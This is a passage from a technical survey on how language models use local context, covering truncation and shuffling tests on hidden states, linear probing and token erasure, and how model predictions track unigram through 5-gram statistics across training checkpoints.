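With $h_\ell$ for the state at layer $\ell$ after the full text, $h_\ell^{(k)}$ for the state after the last $k$ tokens and $\mu_\ell$ for the layer's average, the similarity is

$$s_\ell(k) = \cos\left(h_\ell - \mu_\ell,\; h_\ell^{(k)} - \mu_\ell\right)$$

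Subtracting the average, or centring, matters because the hidden states in a layer often have a large component in common. Suppose every state in a layer starts with a 10, the layer's average is (10, 0), and the two states being compared are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but states from two unrelated texts would score about the same because they share the 10. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

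Centring doesn't remove every distortion. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that a few dimensions reach very large values in the middle layers of some models, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. If only certain tokens have such values, subtracting the mean doesn't remove them, and they can still dominate the cosine.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind ran this test for a series of Alignment Forum posts on how language models recall facts. They expected roughly the first 10–20% of layers to process nearby tokens, and later layers to bring in text more than ten tokens back. The idea is that a long word may be split into several meaningless tokens, which the model has to combine before it can relate the word to anything else. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) calls this the detokenization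 hypothesis.

The results partly support it. With five tokens of context, the similarity is highest in the early layers, falls gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly levels off (the post plots the values but doesn't list them). But the similarity is below 1 even in the early layers, and with ten tokens it is still usually not close to 1. The researchers call this a soft specialisation.

Similarity might be high in early layers simply because a hidden state starts as the current token's embedding and each layer adds a fairly small update. Early states would then change little however much the text was cut. To check this, the team also cut the text down to the current token alone. Even after the first layer, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, so nearby tokens already affect the hidden state substantially at that layer.

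Similarity rises again in the final layer. Google DeepMind's researchers guess that middle layers hold information for predicting later tokens, whereas the final layer mostly helps predict the next token, and local context is often enough for that. They were surprised that the rise didn't start several layers earlier.

Similarity also depends on the type of token. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, it is extremely high for most alphabetic tokens, including word fragments. It is lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and much lower for punctuation. A comma's hidden state may summarise a whole clause, which can be longer than ten tokens. The cut itself could also lower the similarity, because models sometimes give a full stop or newline near the start of a text a hidden state with an unusually large norm, and cutting the text can move an ordinary full stop into that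 position.

### Reading the similarity as a share

A cosine of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the hidden state is local. The post suggests squaring it, which gives 81%. This works if the hidden state is the sum of a local part and a distant part at right angles to each other, and cutting the text simply deletes the distant part. With $L$ and $D$ for the squared lengths of the two parts,

$$s_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{L}{L+D}}, \qquad s_{\text{swap}} = \frac{L}{L+D}$$

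The second formula applies when the distant text is replaced with unrelated text instead of deleted. Each state then has its own distant part, so the cosine equals the local share, and squaring it would underestimate that share. With $L = 81$ and $D = 19$, deleting the distant text gives a cosine of 0.9, and replacing it gives 0.81.

### Shuffling the distant text

Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, divided each text into a long prefix and a short suffix, shuffled tokens in the prefix rather than removing them, and compared the suffix's hidden states before and after. They took the average cosine $s$ between the two versions of a state and subtracted $A$, the average cosine between the states of different tokens, instead of centring the states. The subtraction is needed because a similarity of 0.95 is high if $A$ is 0.3, but not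 if $A$ is 0.99.

The score $s - A$ has a drawback. A hidden state that doesn't change at all has $s = 1$, so its score is $1 - A$. In a layer where $A$ is 0.95, even complete indifference to the distant text gives a score of 0.05, which looks like heavy dependence on it. For states scaled to length 1, one can correct this by dividing by the maximum:

$$\frac{s - A}{1 - A}$$

This is roughly the centred cosine from the truncation test.

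The study compared ten models. Sun and Hsieh trained six of them, each with about half a billion parameters, from scratch on the same web text so that only the architecture would differ. The other four came from the Llama 3 and 3.1 series. On a set of 100 books, Sun and Hsieh first shuffled the beginning of the prefix, then gradually extended the shuffled part towards the suffix.

| Architecture | How the suffix's hidden states respond |
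|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, which pass a running summary from token to token (Mamba-2, mLSTM) | Little change until the shuffling comes close |
| Transformer whose attention weakens with distance (ALiBi) | Little change until the shuffling comes close |
| Hybrids of recurrence and attention (Griffin, HybridMamba) | Gradual change along the whole prefix |
| Transformer with rotary position encoding (RoPE), beyond its training length | Low scores wherever the shuffling ends |
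| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Weak effect of distant text, strong effect of nearby text |

Sun and Hsieh conclude that the RoPE transformer picks up noise from distant text when the input is longer than its training inputs. Its predictions do become very poor at those lengths, but Sun and Hsieh also note that its low scores come mainly from a high $A$, so the limit of $1 - A$ could explain part of the result.

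Shuffling preserves every word in the prefix, so a hidden state that records only that a novel is about whaling may hardly change. This test can therefore make a model seem to rely more on local context than the truncation test would.

Sun and Hsieh also varied a setting of the RoPE transformer that affects how far its attention reaches. Versions that predicted text equally well could differ greatly in how much distant text affected their hidden states and in how well they retrieved a fact from a long input. Loss alone therefore doesn't show how much distant text affects a model's hidden states.

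A newer experiment holds the current token fixed. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses 2,000 texts per model, with 40 texts from different documents for each of 50 frequent final tokens. It compares a text's early hidden state with the endpoint that state eventually reaches and with the endpoints of other texts. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 36% of the endpoints from texts with the same final token were closer to the state than its own endpoint was, compared with 6% for texts with a different final token. The current token therefore explains much of the early similarity. But in all six models, the states were on average already closer to their own endpoints than to those of other texts with the same final token, so they contain some context from the start. That context could come from just the previous token or two, which would fit the idea that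 early layers are mostly local.

### Training a probe to recover tokens

Truncating the context shows how much a hidden state depends on distant text, but not which tokens can be identified from that state. Researchers test this by training a probe to predict a token from a hidden state, then evaluating it on new text. Most use a linear probe, which scores each possible token with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Each layer needs one probe for the current token, another for the previous token, and so on.

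Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, probed the hidden states of small networks on random sequences with a vocabulary of 100. This avoids a common source of error, since in ordinary text a probe could guess "Los" from "Angeles" alone. Networks trained on natural language preserved the current token and the two before it well, and earlier tokens to a modest extent. Networks trained on sequences of independent tokens preserved less context than untrained ones. So training can remove context from hidden states when the context doesn't help prediction.

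A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label from the same set and uses that label wherever the word appears, so "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

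Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network is no better at the real task but far better at memorising. The first layer has slightly higher accuracy than the second, but this may just be because words are easier to recognise there. Accuracy alone can therefore rank layers in the wrong order.

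Control tasks are less useful for measuring local context itself. A probe has to recognise the current word to do the control task, so high control accuracy is evidence that the current token is recoverable, which may be the very thing being measured. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar problem. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that hidden states can themselves contain the information the control task needs.

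### Measuring what the hidden state adds

Conditional probing deals directly with the overlap between neighbouring tokens. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state, then subtract. To apply their method to the previous token, one would use the current token's embedding as the baseline:

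$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_t \to x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = H_{\mathcal V}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) - H_{\mathcal V}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, h_t)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that a probe of a chosen type, such as a linear one, can achieve. Suppose this loss is 7 bits when the probe predicts the previous token from the current token alone, and 2 bits when it is also given the hidden state. The hidden state then adds 5 bits of information about the previous token.

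The formula closely resembles the second term of the chain-rule split, but it measures usable information, which is what a probe of the chosen type can extract. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original, though a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, how easy a token is to read from hidden states affects the usable information but not the exact information.

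The denominators also differ, because the natural one for the 5 bits is the 7 bits of uncertainty about the previous token, while the split divides by the entropy of the hidden states. A hidden state can identify the previous token almost perfectly even if that token accounts for very little of the hidden state's entropy.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to study grammar, named entities and sentiment, not to recover earlier tokens. In ELMo, the ordinary comparison with a baseline showed 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap. In the transformer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information also seemed to decay in later layers, but only the part already available from the embedding decayed, while the part derived from context remained.

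### Token erasure

In most text, the current and previous tokens become gradually harder to recover from the hidden states at higher layers, but at the end of a multi-token word, probe accuracy drops suddenly. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* by training linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 428,000 tokens of varied text. The probes predicted the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one.

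Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". By the end of the early layers, the probes can no longer identify the current and previous tokens from the hidden state at the last token of such words. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. It also occurs at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at "Star". The researchers tested about 81,000 word endings for Llama 2 and 92,000 for Llama 3.

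The drop in accuracy probably didn't happen because the probes saw too few names in training. That would also have lowered accuracy on the first and middle tokens of names, where there was no comparable drop. The probes' training data also contained about as many sequences inside names as outside them.

"Erasure" may still be too strong a word, because a linear probe can also fail when the information is present in a different form. The hidden state presumably still represents "northeastern", and anyone who knows the word and the tokenizer can work out its tokens. In the chain-rule split, the quadgram label would still count as predicting that hidden state. Probes for individual tokens can therefore make a hidden state look less local just when the model has combined its local context into a word.

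Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to search for the units that a model treats as words. About 45% of the sequences they found in Wikipedia with Llama 2 were multi-token words or names. The share was only 5% with Llama 3, whose larger vocabulary splits fewer words. The search missed nearly all the words and names in the text, so erasure is at best a rough sign that a model has formed a unit.

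*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) provides more direct evidence by copying hidden states between runs. It tests at which layer the last token's state contains enough information for the remaining layers to recover the word's usual representation. Copying the state closes 80% of the gap to that representation by layer 2 for two-token words, and by layer 6 (19% of the way through the network) for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three adds about three layers, but each further token adds less than one. This agrees well with the first 10–20% of layers that Google DeepMind's researchers had in mind.

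### Why the methods can disagree

A hidden state could have three components at right angles, with length 10 for the current token, 1 for the previous token and 3 for the topic of the text. Without noise, a linear probe could recover the previous token perfectly. But cutting the text to the last two tokens would give an uncentred cosine of 0.96 with the full state, and cutting it to the current token alone would give 0.95. Including the previous token barely changes the cosine because it contributes less than 1% of the squared length. Soft entropy, which also depends on direction, would probably give it a small share too.

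Truncation has an advantage with rare phrases because it compares two runs on the same text, so it works even for a quadgram that occurs only once. It also captures the combined effect of everything more than $k$ tokens back, which the split can only infer from a residual. However, a text that starts mid-sentence is unusual input, and some of the change may be due to the abrupt start.

The difference between direction and readability also appears in current models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the current token from the hidden states of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. Accuracy is high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, and then partly recovers before falling again near the end.

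Another test compared a sentence's hidden states with those of a paraphrase and those of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The sentence with similar words was closer than the paraphrase most often in the same middle layers where the probes had the most trouble identifying tokens. Wording can apparently still influence the direction of hidden states when a linear probe can't easily recover the exact tokens.

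### What a layer average conceals

Changes at different depths can cancel out when the split is averaged over layers. Suppose local context accounts for 50% of the information in every layer at one checkpoint. At a later checkpoint, it accounts for 80% in the first quarter of the layers and 40% in the rest. If all layers have the same entropy, the average is 50% at both checkpoints, although the early layers have become more local and the rest less local.

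The average can also hide a dip in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues found that the layers where tokens are hardest to recover are often those where another entropy measure, calculated within each text, is low. If soft entropy is also low in those layers, they count for less in the combined share.

### What has been tested across checkpoints

The truncation, shuffling and erasure experiments all used fully trained models. Li and Subramani's study is the one that tracks probe accuracy through pre-training, in OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Their probes predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the hidden state at the word's last token. Accuracy is highest at the earlier checkpoints and tends to decline with further training and in deeper layers. Probes for grammatical features such as the plural and the past tense do well from the earliest checkpoints and improve only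 slightly.

Selectivity for the base form rises gradually over the same period. Because selectivity is the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, the control accuracy must be falling faster. The control labels depend on the exact word form, so the exact string "walked" seems to become harder to read than its connection to "walk". Li and Subramani point out that predicting base forms is harder than predicting a few grammatical categories, but this doesn't explain why accuracy declines between checkpoints tested on the same task.

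For OLMo 2 7B, this agrees with Conklin and colleagues' finding on the information plane that information about the current token falls slowly through most of pre-training. For Pythia 6.9B, the two methods appear to disagree. Its path on the plane is still expanding late in training, while the base form is getting harder to read. Both could be correct if hidden states for different words point in increasingly different directions overall, but in a way that a linear probe is less able to use. Averaging over layers could also hide a decline in the upper ones.

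Truncation could help settle this because it needs neither a probe nor an entropy estimate. For a 512-token text, the extra run on five tokens adds about 1% to the tokens processed, so testing all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take little more compute than running the text through each of them once. The average hidden state would have to be recalculated at every checkpoint, because otherwise a change in the shared component could look like a change in the use of context.

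## Comparing a model's predictions with n-gram predictions during training

Researchers can also follow training by checking how closely a model's next-token probabilities match the predictions of an n-gram model built from the same training data. This comparison doesn't use hidden states. Here n includes the predicted token, so a bigram prediction uses one token of context.

### Making the comparison

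1. Count the n-grams in the text that the model trained on.
2. Turn the counts into predictions, with a rule for n-grams that never occur.
3. Choose test text that is not in the training data. Otherwise the model may simply remember the next word.
4. Run every checkpoint on the test text and save its probabilities.
5. Compare them with the n-gram predictions for each n, and plot the results against the training step.

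Checkpoints need to be close together at the start, because the first changes take only a few hundred or thousand steps.

The second step matters more as n grows. Michaelov and colleagues used a method called Stupid Backoff, which drops the earliest word of the context until it finds a match and multiplies the score by 0.4 each time:

$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})} & \text{if } c(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \; S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2} \dots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

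Here $c$ is the count in the training text. The second line of the printed formula keeps the full context, so it would never reach a shorter one. Suppose "drank cold tea" never occurs, but "tea" follows "cold" 0.3% of the time. The trigram score for "tea" after "drank cold" is then 0.4 × 0.003, or 0.0012. This is the original meaning of back-off, which differs from how Conklin and colleagues use the term for hidden states.

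Stupid Backoff scores don't add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities. They can be used to compute correlations, but not measures that compare whole distributions. Katz back-off, an older method, rescales the estimates so that they add up to 1.

### Three measures that can disagree

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution at each position. With $P$ for the n-gram prediction and $Q$ for the model's, it is

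$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

averaged over positions. With the n-gram prediction first, as here, words that the n-gram model rules out drop out of the sum, so plain bigram counts cause no trouble. In the opposite direction, a single unseen bigram would make the result infinite.

Correlation uses only one number from each distribution, the log probability of the word that actually comes next. It is the correlation between the model's values and the n-gram values across many positions.

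Agreement on the top token is the share of positions where both give the highest probability to the same token.

In the invented example below, only four words can follow "want". Each follows it once in the test text, and three checkpoints make different predictions.

| | to | a | some | tea | Divergence (bits) | Correlation | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram counts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | | | |
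| Checkpoint A | 0.865 | 0.108 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Checkpoint B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.90 | No |
| Checkpoint C | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | Yes |

Checkpoint B has the lowest divergence from the bigram counts, but it is the only one with a different top token. Checkpoint A has a perfect correlation but the worst divergence. It ranks the tokens in the same order as the counts but is far too confident, and scaling all the log-probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. Checkpoint C has the right top token but ranks the others in the wrong order. A claim that a model "matches" a bigram model is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the measure.

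### From unigrams to bigrams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four networks, including a GPT-2-style transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent design), on books and Wikipedia. At about 200 points in each run, they measured how far the networks' predictions diverged from unigram and bigram frequencies.

All four networks' predictions first moved towards the unigram distribution and then away from it. Moving towards it can make individual predictions worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that its unigram probability is lower than its probability when choosing words uniformly at random, yet the LSTM's probability for the word moved towards the unigram value early in training.

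The divergence from the bigram distribution also fell during this phase, but that alone doesn't show that the networks had learned any bigrams. Frequent words are likely after most words, so unigram and bigram predictions overlap. Predicting purely by word frequency would give an average divergence from the bigram predictions of 3.86 bits for the two networks that see only the preceding text, and 5.88 bits for the two that also see the following text. The networks' divergences at this stage were roughly at these values. Better evidence came later, when their divergence from the unigram distribution began to rise while their divergence from the bigram distribution kept falling. The bigram divergence then reached a minimum and rose too. The paper plots these curves but doesn't list the steps at which they turn.

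Both the LSTM and the transformers followed this sequence. The LSTM's design might explain its behaviour, since it reads tokens one after another. But the transformers had to learn from scratch which positions are adjacent, so nothing in their design favoured the previous token. Chang and Bergen suggest that the sequence may come from the task of predicting text.

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, found a similar order with a less direct method. They used BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. A model passes on a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, for example "Galileo had talked to Bell" over "This car had talked to Bell". They recorded a small transformer's accuracy on each test during training, then correlated these scores with those of n-gram models.

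The correlation with the unigram model started high and dropped quickly. From some point on, the transformer resembled the bigram model more than any other n-gram model, but this similarity also peaked early and then declined. The study shows only that the transformer and the bigram model did well or badly on the same tests, because it doesn't compare next-word probabilities. Some of the tests can also be passed without knowing grammar. The unigram model, which ignores context, scored 100% on seven of the tests and 0% on eight.

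Choshen and colleagues also trained two transformers that couldn't use word order, one of which saw only the last five words. Early in training, the ordinary transformer resembled both of these more than it resembled any n-gram model. The n-gram models became the closer match only later. This complicates the step from unigrams to bigrams, since a model may start to use which words are nearby before it uses exactly where they are.

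### Continuing to 5-grams

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the comparison to wider contexts in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five GPT-2-style models of 124 million parameters on web text and saved 222 checkpoints of each. On a million tokens of held-out text, they correlated the language models' surprisal with that of n-gram models for n from 1 to 5.

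The model's predictions matched unigram predictions most closely around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. The closest matches with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions came later, in that order.

Here too, some of the early rise for longer n-grams comes from their overlap with shorter ones. In this data, unigram and 5-gram log-probabilities have a correlation of 0.63. Even a perfect unigram predictor would therefore seem to match a 5-gram model fairly well, so a later peak is more informative than a high correlation.

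Chang and colleagues had checkpoints of the models continue 100 passages, with a setting that strongly favours likely tokens. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". After 10,000 steps, the models mostly produced coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

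The output at step 1,000 is odd for a model at its unigram peak. A real unigram model gives the same token the highest probability whatever came before, so its most likely token after "the" could not be "first". The models' most likely tokens therefore already depended on context when their probabilities over a million tokens were closest to plain token frequencies. The table shows the same kind of disagreement between measures.

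The five runs were most similar almost exactly when they matched the unigram distribution. Their similarity then fell slowly until they approached 5-gram predictions, and rose for the rest of training. Even at this low point, the correlation between runs was above 0.95, so the differences were small.

A model can make its best prediction of a token early in training and still hardly learn that token. The researchers looked at 122 tokens that the models seemed to learn extremely early, although their 5-gram probability was extremely low. For 89% of these, the best prediction came within the first 1,000 steps, and the surprise then rose substantially. But for 96%, the predictions never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

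### Testing models on text made from n-grams

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, instead tested models on artificial text. They counted n-grams in the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and used the counts to generate the text. The generator draws each token of unigram text independently, according to its overall frequency, and each token of bigram text based only on the token before it. They generated 4,096 sequences of about 2,000 tokens for each n from 1 to 4, then measured the loss on these sequences for checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

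Measuring a model's loss on text sampled from an n-gram model shows whether the model uses more context than the text contains. In real text, "to" often follows "want", so a good model gives it a high probability there. In unigram text, "to" is no more likely after "want" than anywhere else, so the same prediction raises the loss. The lowest possible average loss is 2.89 bits per byte on unigram text and 2.04 on bigram text.

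On both unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a minimum between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. The minimum came earlier on unigram text. Changing the random seed made little difference. In two small models, the researchers also tried a slower start to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and this made little difference either. The loss on 3-gram text merely levelled off around the time of the rise, and the loss on 4-gram text never rose.

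After step 1,024, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, the use of patterns within the current input. On this explanation, the models stopped predicting ordinary sentences once the input contained enough random text, but they had not gone back to simple predictions in general.

Their evidence is how Pythia 12B's loss changes along each sequence. At early checkpoints, the loss was about the same at every position. After step 8,000, it declined towards the end of bigram sequences, as expected if the model uses the earlier part of a sequence to learn what kind of text it is reading. On unigram text, a weaker decline had already appeared by step 1,000. The researchers describe the link to the second fall as correlational.

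A low loss late in training is ambiguous in this test. Looking separately at the first few dozen tokens of each sequence is safer, because the model has had little chance to adapt by then.

Some of the smaller models got worse again near the end of training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to keep the simple n-gram features they learned early, while smaller ones replace them with more sophisticated features.

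### How often an n-gram rule gives the model's top token

A single n-gram model may be the wrong comparison if a transformer uses different amounts of context at different positions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) therefore compares each prediction with a large set of n-gram rules. A rule can keep each of the last few tokens, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses the tokens that followed "the tired dog" in the training data. Another drops "tired" and uses what followed "the dog". A third uses what followed "the" and "dog" with any single token between them.

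At each position, the method finds the rule whose distribution is closest to the transformer's. It measures closeness by variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With the richest set of rules, the closest rule and the transformer had the same top token for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

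These figures are much higher than any single n-gram model would be expected to reach, because the method chooses the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. With hundreds of rules available, one will sometimes agree by luck. Nguyen calls the result a description, not an explanation, because it gives no way to predict which rule will fit. Someone given only the text therefore could not use the rules to reproduce 79% of the transformer's choices.

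The rules that best fit the model's predictions use little context early in training and more context later.

Nguyen trained the same transformer five times on TinyStories with the data in different orders. Some n-gram rule usually fitted the transformer's predictions well in contexts where the five versions agreed closely, even if the context was rare in the training data, but the fit was often poor where they disagreed. Some of the distance between a transformer's predictions and n-gram predictions may therefore be noise from one training run, which averaging over several runs would reduce.

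### The same order in different architectures and sizes

The studies so far mostly used one family of transformers each. Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the sequence depends on architecture, data or size, with 1,418 model instances, where an instance is one model at one checkpoint. These come from 81 training runs:

- 55 runs of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with ten runs each for the five smallest sizes.
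- 8 runs of GPT-2-style models with 117 or 345 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
- The 18 small models that the researchers trained themselves on OpenWebText, six each of a transformer and two recurrent designs without attention, Mamba and RWKV.

The instances are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar. All results for models above 410 million parameters also come from a single run per size.

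The researchers calculated the correlations on 77,999 words in sentences from FineWeb, a large web dataset. Each word is at least the fifth in its sentence, and the sentences do not occur in either training corpus. Because the models have different tokenizers, the researchers counted n-grams of whole words and used only test words that are a single token for every model.

In all the models, the correlation with n-gram log-probabilities peaked for shorter n-grams first and then for longer ones. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the predictions moved away from shorter n-grams as well as toward longer ones. From step 80 onwards, any two of the 18 small models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with each other at the same step, even across architectures.

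This rules out attention as the cause of the sequence. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since different random seeds gave almost identical curves. But the evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models early in training.

The larger Pythia models' predictions moved much further from those of shorter n-grams than the small models' did, although both ended with a similar correlation with longer n-grams. The divergences that Belrose and colleagues measured in Pythia show a similar pattern. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity to learn more complex relations and so continue to depend on short n-grams. By the time the larger models had moved away from n-grams, they were also beginning to do better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

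### When the peaks occur

Few papers report when the peaks occur, and those papers measure different things. The token counts below are the step counts multiplied by the number of tokens per step.

| Model | Event | Training step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124M | Highest correlation with unigrams | About 1,000 | 33 million |
| Pythia, 14M to 12B | Lowest loss on unigram and bigram text | 64 to 256 | 134 to 537 million |
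| Pythia, 14M to 12B | Loss on that text stops rising | 1,024 | 2.1 billion |
| Pythia 12B | In-context learning visible on bigram text | After 8,000 | More than 16.7 billion |

Pythia got through the first phase in fewer steps than the GPT-2-style models, but it needed more tokens. It processes about 64 times as many tokens per step, so each update is more reliable, but it makes fewer updates for the same number of tokens. Michaelov and colleagues also found no simple rule for the timing. Their OpenWebText models generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, although they processed only a quarter as many tokens per step, and counting tokens instead of steps didn't explain the timing any better. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier, but of the two sizes of GPT-2-style model, the smaller was earlier.

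The order of the phases is therefore much better established than their timing. Anyone comparing hidden states with outputs should measure both on the same run, because a peak at step 1,000 in one model is weak evidence of when another model will peak. A thousand steps is also a long time this early in training. Pythia's loss on unigram text had already fallen and risen again by step 1,000, and in Conklin's thesis the early concentration of Pythia 410M's hidden states happens in the same period.

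### What "98% of the variance" means

Michaelov and colleagues also report that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. The figure comes from a linear regression fitted separately to each instance:

$$\log Q(w) = a + b_1 \log P_1(w) + b_5 \log P_5(w) + b_s\, s(w) + \text{error}$$

$Q$ is the model's probability for the test word, $P_1$ and $P_5$ are the unigram and 5-gram predictions, and $s$ measures how similar the word's meaning is to that of the preceding words. The researchers calculated $s$ by comparing the test word's standard vector with the average vector for its context. They put all the variables on a common scale so that the coefficients are comparable.

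The coefficients go through three phases. At first, the unigram coefficient rises sharply from about zero and the similarity coefficient rises with it, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. Then the unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises. In the last phase, all of them begin to level off. The early effect of similarity fits the result from the transformers without word order, because the average vector of the context doesn't depend on word order either.

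The regression explains the most variance at the unigram peak, early in training, explaining 86% to 98% of it depending on the model. At that point, the models have learned little beyond how common each word is. The explained variance then falls as the models improve, and it falls furthest in the largest Pythia models, though never below 50%.

The 98% also can't be divided among the three quantities, because they overlap. A common word tends to be likely after any context, and the similarity measure correlates with frequency, at 0.67 to 0.69 for one set of word vectors and about 0.35 for the other. The regression can estimate what each quantity adds to the other two, but most of what they explain together can't be attributed to any one of them.

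For the same reason, the unigram coefficient in finished models is hard to interpret. It stays above zero, which Michaelov and colleagues take to mean that models give common words too much probability compared with a 5-gram model. They may be right, but many 5-grams are rare or absent from the corpus, so the 5-gram estimates contain errors. In a regression, word frequency will correct for some of these errors even if the language model has no such bias.

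Explaining the variance between words is different from matching the loss. Suppose a model gives every correct word twice the probability that the regression predicts. The constant $a$ absorbs the difference, so the percentage of variance explained stays the same, even though the model's loss is 1 bit per word lower, which is a large improvement.

Predictions that explain a high percentage of the variance can still have sizeable errors, because word probabilities vary so much. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits, explaining 98% of the variance leaves a typical error of about 0.6 bits, or a factor of 1.5 in the probability. Explaining 50% leaves a typical error of about 2.8 bits, or a factor of 7.

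Finally, the choice of text favors n-grams. The model sees only the start of a single sentence, so it can't use earlier paragraphs. The researchers also excluded sentences with capital letters after the first word. This removes most names, and repeated names are a typical case where distant text helps prediction. The three quantities would probably explain less in the middle of a long document.

### Why a falling match doesn't show that information is gone

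A model's outputs can stop matching bigram predictions without the model forgetting bigrams. This has to happen when the model learns to use the previous token as well as the current one.

Suppose half of all cases of "bank" follow "savings" and half follow "river". The next word is "account" 70% of the time after "savings bank" and 10% of the time after "river bank". The bigram prediction is the average of the two:

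$$P(\text{account} \mid \text{bank}) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$$

A model at its bigram peak predicts 0.4 in both cases. A better model predicts 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other, so it no longer matches the bigram prediction in either. But its predictions still depend on the current token, and their average over all cases of "bank" is exactly the bigram value.

If we count only whether the next word is "account" and put the better model's distribution first in the divergence formula, its average divergence from the bigram prediction is 0.30 bits. This equals the information that the previous token adds about whether "account" comes next, so the divergence here measures what the better model has gained over the bigram model.

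The chain-rule split treats the hidden states in the same way. When a model starts to distinguish "savings bank" from "river bank", the previous token adds information, but the information about the current token need not shrink. It may shrink anyway, as it does slowly in OLMo 2 7B through most of pre-training, but only measuring the hidden states can show that. The small sets of weights that produce bigram predictions also peak later in training than the outputs' match with bigrams.

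A close match doesn't show what the hidden states contain either. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can give a token the same probability at two checkpoints for different reasons. For example, it may do so at the first because the token is common and at the second because of more subtle reasoning. A model whose output matches the unigram distribution may already have plenty of context in its hidden states without yet using it in its predictions.

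## Finding the parts of the network that carry n-gram predictions

Researchers can look for the weights that produce n-gram predictions by searching for the smallest set that still makes bigram predictions, disabling a neuron and measuring how much the loss rises, or following individual attention heads through training. DeepSeek has instead given a model a separate memory for n-grams and examined what changes in the rest of the network.

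### Training a mask over the weights

The search in *Bigram Subnetworks* leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a mask over them. The mask multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. During the search these numbers move towards 0 or 1, until the mask either keeps a weight or removes it. The search minimises

$$\text{CE}(P, Q_{\text{mask}}) + \lambda\,\bar m$$

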